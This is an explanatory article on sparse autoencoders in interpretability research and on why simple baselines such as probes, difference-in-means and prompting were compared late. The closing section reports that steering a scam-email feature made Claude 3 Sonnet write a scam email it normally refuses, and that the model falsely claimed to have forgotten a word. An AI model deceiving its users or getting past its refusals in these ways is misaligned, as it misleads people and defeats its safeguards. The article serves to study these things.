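# Why interpretability research skipped simple baselines during the sparse autoencoder boom

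## Sparse autoencoders, probes and prompting, and when they were compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can find out why a model gave a particular answer by reading its code. Between late 2023 and early 2025, much of the field's effort went into the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits the model's internal state into pieces that people can often name.

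Simpler tools do some of the same jobs as SAEs. Researchers can train a linear classifier on labelled examples to detect something in a model's internal state, or write the model an instruction to change its behaviour. For most of the SAE boom, few papers checked whether SAEs did either job better. In early 2025, researchers made that comparison in three separate projects, and the simpler methods mostly did better.

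### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes each token in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the vector that one layer passes to the next (the "residual stream") has 512 entries. The activations at a layer must contain whatever the model has computed by then about a word's meaning or the topic of the passage.

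Each layer also contains a sub-network called an MLP, which has its own activation vector. Each entry in that vector is a neuron. The obvious approach, interpreting a model one neuron at a time, often fails because the passages where a neuron's value is high have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

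The explanation that shaped the field is the superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are *almost* at right angles, so a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions. The drawback is interference, in which an active concept makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if each concept is absent from most text, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. The networks stored only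 the two most important concepts when all five were present most of the time, but began to store the others as well when the concepts were rare. A neuron in such a network responds slightly to many directions, which is why it would look polysemantic.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explicitly distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. In it, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two options,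 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up firing for two unrelated kinds of input.

The case for SAEs depends on neurons being poor units to study. By late 2026 researchers were disputing that too, with results that those choosing their tools in 2023 did not have. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons of the image model InceptionV1. Earlier work had looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, and found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026),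 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions and only a few are active at a time, then finding them is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning: given many vectors, find a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of just a few of them. An SAE is a cheap approximate way of solving it. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$:

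$$h = f(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E)$$

$$x' = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_D$ are matrices of learned weights and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. The function $f$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. (When people take a latent to stand for a concept they call it a feature.) Training adjusts the weights to minimise

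$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Designers usually fix the length of each latent's direction at 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making $h$ sparser, by shrinking $h$ and enlarging $W_D$ to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest latents.

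In a toy example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The rows of $W_E$ are the same three vectors, $b_D$ = (3, 1), $b_E$ = 0, $\lambda$ = 0.1, and $f$ is ReLU. The input is $x$ = (5, 1).

1. Subtracting $b_D$ leaves (2, 0).
2. Multiplying by $W_E$ gives 2, −1 and −1, one number per latent.
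3. ReLU removes the negatives, so $h$ = (2, 0, 0).
4. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + (3, 1) = (5, 1), which is $x$ exactly.

The reconstruction error is zero, the penalty is 0.1 × 2, and the loss is 0.2. The two values of −1 were interference, and ReLU set them to zero. The method relies on concepts being rare, because the reconstruction is less accurate when two coincide. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 2, the activation is (4, 2.73), the encoder gives $h$ = (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (3.5, 1.87). The correct latents are active, but at half strength, and the loss rises to 1.2.

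Real SAEs differ from this mainly in size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents.

An SAE's loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the latents are meaningful or useful. Researchers hoped that good reconstruction plus sparsity would yield the model's own concepts, and experiments on artificial data supported this. In Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated fake activations from directions they had chosen, trained an SAE on them and recovered the directions for a range of sparsity penalties. When the penalty was too low, the SAE could reconstruct its inputs well and still miss the true directions. Researchers don't know the true directions in a language model, so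 they used proxy metrics: how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how few latents it uses, and how easily someone can describe those latents.

The descriptions come from automated labelling. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. A language model is shown passages on which a latent is active and describes what they share. A language model then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One of their latents, which the labelling model described as instances of the letter "W" and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning that predicted activity tended to be slightly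 lower where actual activity was higher. A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the latent is useful.

### Probes, difference-in-means, steering and prompting

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a property somebody already cares about. Suppose the property is whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. The researcher gathers messages of both sorts, runs them through the model, records an activation for each and fits a classifier

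$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best match the labels. For a vector of 512 entries that means 513 numbers to learn, where an SAE with 4,096 latents on the same vector has about 4.2 million weights. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

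Difference-in-means is simpler still, and involves no training. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative ones, and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{x \in H^+} x \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{x \in H^-} x$$

with $H^+$ and $H^-$ the two sets of activations. If the positives in the toy case above average (5, 1) and the negatives (3, 1), then $w$ = (2, 0), which is the direction of the first latent. To detect the property in a new activation, one takes the dot product with $w$. The labels need not cost much. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. They had a language model help generate the examples at less than $0.00006 each, so a concept's whole training set cost under a cent.

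Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest form replaces the activation $x$ at some layer with $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $w$ can come from difference-in-means, a probe's weights or the decoder column of an SAE latent, so these methods can be compared on the same task. Increasing $\alpha$ brings out more of the concept but also tends to damage the model's other abilities.

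Prompting needs none of this apparatus. A researcher can tell a model to talk about a topic, or ask a language model whether a passage has some property. But users can get around an instruction with a jailbreak (a message worded to defeat the model's restrictions), and even when an instruction works, it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

| Method | Labelled examples | Access to activations | Work before first use |
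|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training | Read; also write for steering | Train a dictionary on up to billions of activations |
| Automated labelling | None | Read | Language-model calls for every latent |
| Linear probe | Yes, for each property | Read; also write for steering | Fit one small classifier |
| Difference-in-means | Yes, for each property | Read; also write for steering | Two averages and a subtraction |
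| Prompting | None | None | Write an instruction |

The first row shows the main attraction of SAEs. One expensive training run covers thousands of concepts, possibly including some that nobody thought to look for, while a probe finds only what its labels define. Comparing the two on a labelled task therefore favours the probe. This is a fair objection to such comparisons, but it applies only where labels are easy to get.

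### Other decompositions, random controls and downstream tasks

Papers on SAEs did contain baselines from the start. The trouble is that the word covers comparisons which support quite different claims.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE latents with other ways of splitting an activation into parts. They ran automated labelling on the latents, on the activation's individual coordinates, and on the directions found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent ones. The SAE latents scored higher overall, though barely so in the model's last layer. This is good evidence that SAEs produce more describable parts than those alternatives do, but it doesn't show whether describable parts are useful for any task.

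The choice of baseline and metric matters even within this sort of comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared SAEs with MLP neurons by how many units it takes to account for a behaviour, and found neurons just as sparse. Neurons are also the easiest baseline to use, since they need neither a trained dictionary nor labels, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

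A random control repeats the analysis on something without the structure in question, to see what it scores anyway. Cunningham and colleagues included a mild version by labelling random directions in the same trained model. A harsher version randomises the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on the activations of untrained networks, which had learned no concepts, had reconstruction and labelling scores similar to those from trained models. A high average score therefore cannot by itself show that an SAE has recovered something the model learned. SAEs may still find something in trained models, since two sets of latents can differ in ways that the averages miss. Such controls have since become more prominent, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is devoted to them.

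Comparisons with a simple method on a downstream task remained rare. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported on Google DeepMind's own tests in 2025, define such a task as one that can be described without reference to interpretability. Examples include detecting harmful requests and making a model forget how to build a weapon. The SAE method should be compared with whatever a practitioner would otherwise use, and both methods should have the same information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) require such a comparison between a classifier built on SAE latents and a supervised probe on the original activations. Wu and colleagues met the requirement for equal information in steering and detection by also testing a version of the SAE method that used the labelled examples to pick its latent.

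A method can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. SAE latents may be easier to describe than neurons and still be worse detectors than a probe. Conversely, Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of what it does inside the model is false. So losing on a downstream task does not refute the claim that SAE latents are interpretable, and outperforming principal component analysis was never evidence that SAEs were useful.

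Smith and colleagues give two reasons to count downstream losses against SAEs. They argue that if SAEs are eventually to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers, they should already make something new possible. They also argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives. The best reply is that SAEs are valuable for exploration, where nobody yet knows what to label, and that tests with labels cannot measure this. Smith and colleagues partly accept this reply. They expect SAEs to remain useful for tracking down puzzling failures, and they concede that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones. But usefulness for exploration is a much narrower promise than the original one, and it needs its own downstream tests, with exploration as the task.

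### The dates, and how long the delay was

- **14 September 2022:** Elhage and colleagues publish the superposition hypothesis with their toy models.
- **Later in 2022:** Conjecture releases its interim report, which tries an SAE on toy data and, tentatively, on a small language model.
- **September 2023:** Cunningham and colleagues train SAEs on the Pythia models.
- **4 October 2023:** Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, publish their decomposition of a one-layer model.
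- **May 2024:** Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applies the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **2024:** Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and another group releases Llama Scope for a model from Meta.
- **28 January 2025:** Wu and colleagues release AxBench, in which prompting steers best and SAEs trail on both steering and detection.
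- **February 2025:** Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report that on 113 classification datasets SAEs give no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.
- **26 March 2025:** Smith and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and that their team is giving SAE research a lower priority.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Autumn 2023 is the most sensible choice, because from then on researchers could have compared SAEs trained on real language models with probes. Counting from 4 October 2023, the delay was just under 16 months to AxBench and just under 18 to the Google DeepMind report. Counting from the work of 2022 makes it more than two years, but that seems too harsh, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had no SAE to test on a language model and Conjecture's researchers described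 their results as preliminary and incomplete. Counting from the first result on a large commercial model, in May 2024, makes it eight to ten months.

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues listed five papers from 2024 that had tried SAEs on a practical task or something close to one. Three were favourable. Marks and colleagues used features to find and remove bias in classifiers, Smith and Brinkmann used them to spot misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and Karvonen and colleagues found that switching latents off was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for search patterns) when labelled data were scarce. The other two were unfavourable. Chaudhary and Geiger found latents worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography, and Farrell and colleagues found them less effective than existing methods at removing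 knowledge relevant to bioweapons.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* recounts that Kantamneni's group had also published a first, more favourable look at SAE probes a few months before its paper. On steering, Wu and colleagues cite several earlier evaluations of SAEs, which had mixed results.

"Skipped" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody tested simple baselines. The favourable papers each examined a single case in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues judged that those papers' baselines varied in rigour. For steering, Wu and colleagues found no benchmark that compared the competing methods directly, so they had to build one to compare SAEs with prompting.

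## The first papers of 2023 and the comparisons they chose

Two papers started the SAE boom in autumn 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues. Both teams tested their method with some care, but neither trained a linear probe. They compared SAE latents only with neurons and other label-free alternatives because they wanted to show that latents are easier to understand.

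### Comparisons with neurons and other decompositions

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the activation has entries, or 1,024 for the smaller model. Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer model on 100 billion tokens and mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 latents. They left out of this analysis 168 latents that never fired and another 292 that fired less than once in a million examples.

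The table lists the comparisons in the two papers. PCA and ICA are principal and independent component analysis.

| Paper | SAE latents compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Single coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA | Automated labelling | Latents well ahead in early layers, level with ICA in the second-to-last, barely ahead in the last |
| Cunningham and colleagues | PCA; a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty | Edits needed to change the model's answer | Fewer and smaller edits with latents |
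| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons | Human rating out of 14 | Median 12 for latents, 0 for neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons | Picking out the next tokens that a unit favours (guessing gives 50%) | 74% for latents, 58% for neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons | Correlation with the closest match in a second model | Median 0.72 for latents, 0.46 for neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | Latents from a model with shuffled weights | Automated labelling | Higher median for the shuffled model |

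Cunningham and colleagues checked for ways their labelling comparison might unfairly favour SAEs. A latent fires only when the activation extends far enough along its direction, whereas a PCA direction counts as active for everything on one side of a dividing plane. Latents are therefore active less often, which might make them easier to describe. To test this, the researchers limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as an SAE has, which closed only a small part of the gap. They also rescored everything on randomly chosen passages, without the usual share picked for high activity. The scores fell, but the latents still scored highest.

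Some of the four alternatives were weak, though. Single coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to describe than random directions. ICA did best, but it converged slowly, so the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations, while they trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million.

Their second test examined how latents affect the model's predictions. They took sentences in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". They also ran a version with another name in Bob's place and saved the latents' values. Then they copied those values into the original run, a few latents at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for the other version. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M, getting equally close took fewer changes with latents than with PCA directions. But sparser dictionaries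 reconstructed activations less accurately, so the predictions stayed further from the target even after every change.

A supervised comparison was possible here too, since the researchers knew which name they were changing. Makelov made one in June 2024, nine months later, and it came out well for SAEs, as the title reports: *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. (IOI is the usual name for the Alice and Bob task.)

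Adam Jermyn, a coauthor of Bricken and colleagues' paper, did its human ratings without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. Earlier work had tended to look only at the passages where a neuron fires most strongly, and there a polysemantic neuron can seem to represent a single thing. Jermyn therefore rated samples from the whole range of activity, 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The sample is small and the rater was a coauthor, but it's hard to attribute a gap of 12 points out of 14 between latents and neurons to that.

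Both papers also measured how well the model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. In one layer of Pythia-70M, the swap raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token) from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary preserved 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to prediction, where 0% is the performance of a model with the layer's output deleted, which is a very poor model. In an appendix they note that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reaches similarly high percentages, though they don't show the data. That transformer was a simple baseline for this measure as well, and it makes 79% look much less impressive.

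### Why a probe seemed beside the point

Automated labelling, the one measure that both papers used, makes little sense for a probe, whose direction already has a description. More importantly, both teams wanted to learn what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. For example, Bricken and colleagues found latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one for base64, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another on digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. It was firing on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. To find this with a probe, someone would first have had to suspect the distinction and label strings accordingly.

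A larger hope, which Elhage and colleagues had named enumerative safety, motivated this. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features and could explain its computations in terms of them, they could guarantee that it would not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Cunningham and colleagues call this "an ambitious dream" and hope that their techniques are a step towards it. Labels don't help with the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting kinds of deception that nobody has thought of. A probe trained on known examples may miss them, whereas a complete list of features would include whatever concepts the model uses for them.

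### What a probe could have tested

This reasoning is sound for discovery, but the papers promised more. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a specific feature and change its behaviour in predictable ways. Anyone who wants to monitor for a specific feature has already named it and can usually label some examples, so the obvious alternative is a probe trained on those examples.

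Linear probes can also test whether a dictionary is complete. If it lists all of a model's concepts, then for any of those concepts that a probe can read from the activations, the dictionary should contain a latent, or a small group of latents, that detects the concept about as well. A researcher can pick a concept, label some text and compare the probe with the latents. No number of these tests could prove that a dictionary is complete, but a few clear failures would cast serious doubt on it.

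To show that certain latents respond to what they appear to respond to, Bricken and colleagues wrote simple programs to label text by estimating how likely it was to be Arabic script, a DNA sequence, base64 or Hebrew. The correlation between each program's output and the activity of the matching latent was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. For comparison, they looked at the neuron whose activity was most similar to each latent's, and each of these neurons also responded to many other things.

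The Arabic latent's score of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing what the best single direction would score. The latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", for instance, where a different latent fired instead. A probe trained on the same labels would have shown how much better one direction could do. A probe would have been even more useful for base64, where the latent scored 0.38. The researchers attributed that score mostly to their program, which also counts hexadecimal strings, although the model has a separate latent for those. If a probe had also scored about 0.4, the SAE would not have been the problem. A probe score of 0.9 would have shown that the activations contained a direction for the whole category and that the SAE had split it into pieces.

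The extra work would have been tiny, since the researchers had already collected 10 billion activations. They say they chose these contexts for being easy to define, so a good result would not have proved much, though a bad one would have been hard to explain away.

They also knew about probes. They cite Gurnee and colleagues, who earlier in 2023 had used sparse probes (limited to reading a few neurons), and they note that some of their own latents resemble features found in that work, such as one for French. They more likely left probes out because a probe was not relevant to their question.

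A probe can succeed because information is present in the activations, even if the model never uses it. So when a probe detects something better than any latent does, the dictionary hasn't necessarily missed one of the *model's* concepts. Bricken and colleagues tested directly whether the model used the latents. When they switched off the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they held a latent at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the latent's description. This is good evidence that these latents play a part in the computation, which a classifier score can't show. Judging the thousands of latents without labels requires tasks where no labels exist, which researchers built later.

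### Shuffled weights, and two earlier lessons

The evidence also did not rule out that an SAE was finding patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned from it. Text has regularities of its own, and many of them remain in a network's activations.

Interpretability researchers had met this problem before. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues studied heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced much the same map, so such a map cannot explain what the classifier learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real grammatical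 ones may just be memorising words, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. Probes therefore need controls too, especially flexible probes with layers of their own.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers inside each of their model's weight matrices, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on bits of LaTeX or code with no pattern the researchers could make out. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone has.

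A more awkward result, reported in an appendix, is that the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score on automated labelling than the trained model's. The researchers had a good explanation, which was that the shuffled model had more latents that fire on only one token, and these are trivial to describe. Once they set those aside, the trained model's latents scored higher, and the shuffled model's remaining latents did about as well as polysemantic neurons. Human raters also favoured the trained model, though partly because the scale gave points for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model can't have.

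By October 2023 there was evidence from one very small model that a trained network and a scrambled one can get similar average labelling scores. Cunningham and colleagues had relied on these scores for their main comparison and had not tested a random model.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They made random models in three ways:

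- They replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token at the start.
- They used the model's own weights from before its training began.

They also needed a case in which labelling should fail, so they kept the trained model but gave it fresh noise for every token. This way, the same word never produced the same input twice.

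For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether each latent fires on the marked tokens. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the AUROC for noise inputs was close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The sample latents help to explain this. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, running shoes or simulators. A latent from the trained model responded to several words to do with economic development. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens,

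$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, and in the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained model had latents that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions. SAEs did find something extra in trained models, then, but the average score hid it.

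There is a simple reason why a random network has anything for an SAE to find. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is mostly zeros because few things are present at once. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is again a sum of a few directions, with the same $z$. Only the directions have changed, so the sparsity remains and an SAE can detect it even if the network has learned nothing. Real networks are not purely linear, and Heap and colleagues found signs in toy models that random layers may even increase the sparsity. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

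The public response was fairly calm. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers had called the results valid but thought the labelling procedure explained part of them. That explanation fits the entropy measurements. A procedure that gives full marks for "fires on this word" gives them to latents that a random network can easily produce.

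Board games provide better evidence for SAEs. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because rare things in text, such as unusual words, tend to be meaningful in themselves, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. If so, comparing against a random model matters most for language models, which most SAE research studied.

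The same paper cites the 2023 control as a case in which labelling scores effectively separated trained from random models, but Bricken and colleagues report the opposite for the median score in their appendix. Even researchers working on this exact problem seem to have overlooked that result.

### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026 by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. Its first experiment used artificial data, as Conjecture's researchers had in 2022, but with 32 concepts per dimension instead of two. The data had 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity.

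When all the concepts were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. Three other designs recovered almost none (one found 3 out of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best design recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%. They mostly missed the rare concepts, which are probably the ones that matter for a list that is supposed to catch deception. The data were artificial in an important way because the concepts occurred independently of each other, but the result still shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right directions.

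For the tests on real models, the researchers trained three restricted versions of each SAE. The first kept its latent directions fixed at random values and learned only which inputs should make each latent fire. The second had random firing patterns and learned only the thresholds and the directions. In the third, called soft-frozen, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

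The paper's summary says these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on automated labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which means changing one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. But each baseline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The table gives the separate scores for one SAE design in the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

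| Version | Variance explained | Detection with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random firing patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline performs about as well as the fully trained SAEs on every test. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and the 0.55 for random directions is only slightly better. In a later layer of the same model and in Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so those comparisons are weak evidence either way. On labelling, only about 30% of the latents with random firing patterns scored above 0.7.

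The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that it started out knowing nothing about. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting point. That is correct, but a latent can be useful at 0.6. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31, detection fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These are modest losses, so the objection explains only part of the result.

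"Match" is too strong a word. When the researchers repeated the experiments with three random seeds across several layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

Still, the control shows that random directions can give a detection score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a latent stands for a concept. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right. Their work also leaves the older gap open, because all three baselines are modified SAEs rather than ordinary probes on the full activation.

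Others have applied the same idea to reproducibility. Bricken and colleagues had treated similarity between the latents of two separately trained models as a sign that latents are real, and used neurons for comparison. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different seeds against random dictionaries. When SAEs are trained with little compute, their reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between their directions is still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

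Controls like these take little compute. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the three baselines add a day and a half. Controls would have taken even less time in 2023, when a training run by Cunningham and colleagues finished in under an hour. Repeating one for each of the six layers of Pythia-70M with random weights would have taken less than six hours, plus the language-model calls for labelling.

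## The Golden Gate Claude demonstration of 2024

The teams of 2023 had worked with very small models, and nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a model that people actually use. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reported that they did work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. Two days later, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Sonnet that could hardly stop talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. This became the best-known example of what an SAE can do, but it was an example of steering, and a written instruction can steer a model too.

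### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

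Some of the features were far more abstract than anything in the 2023 papers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to mentions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another feature seemed to represent errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable ("rihgt") in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers forced it to three times its normal maximum on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

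Much of the paper concerns features that might matter for safety, such as those for security holes, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons. Turning up a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it normally refuses to do. In a case study on deception, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

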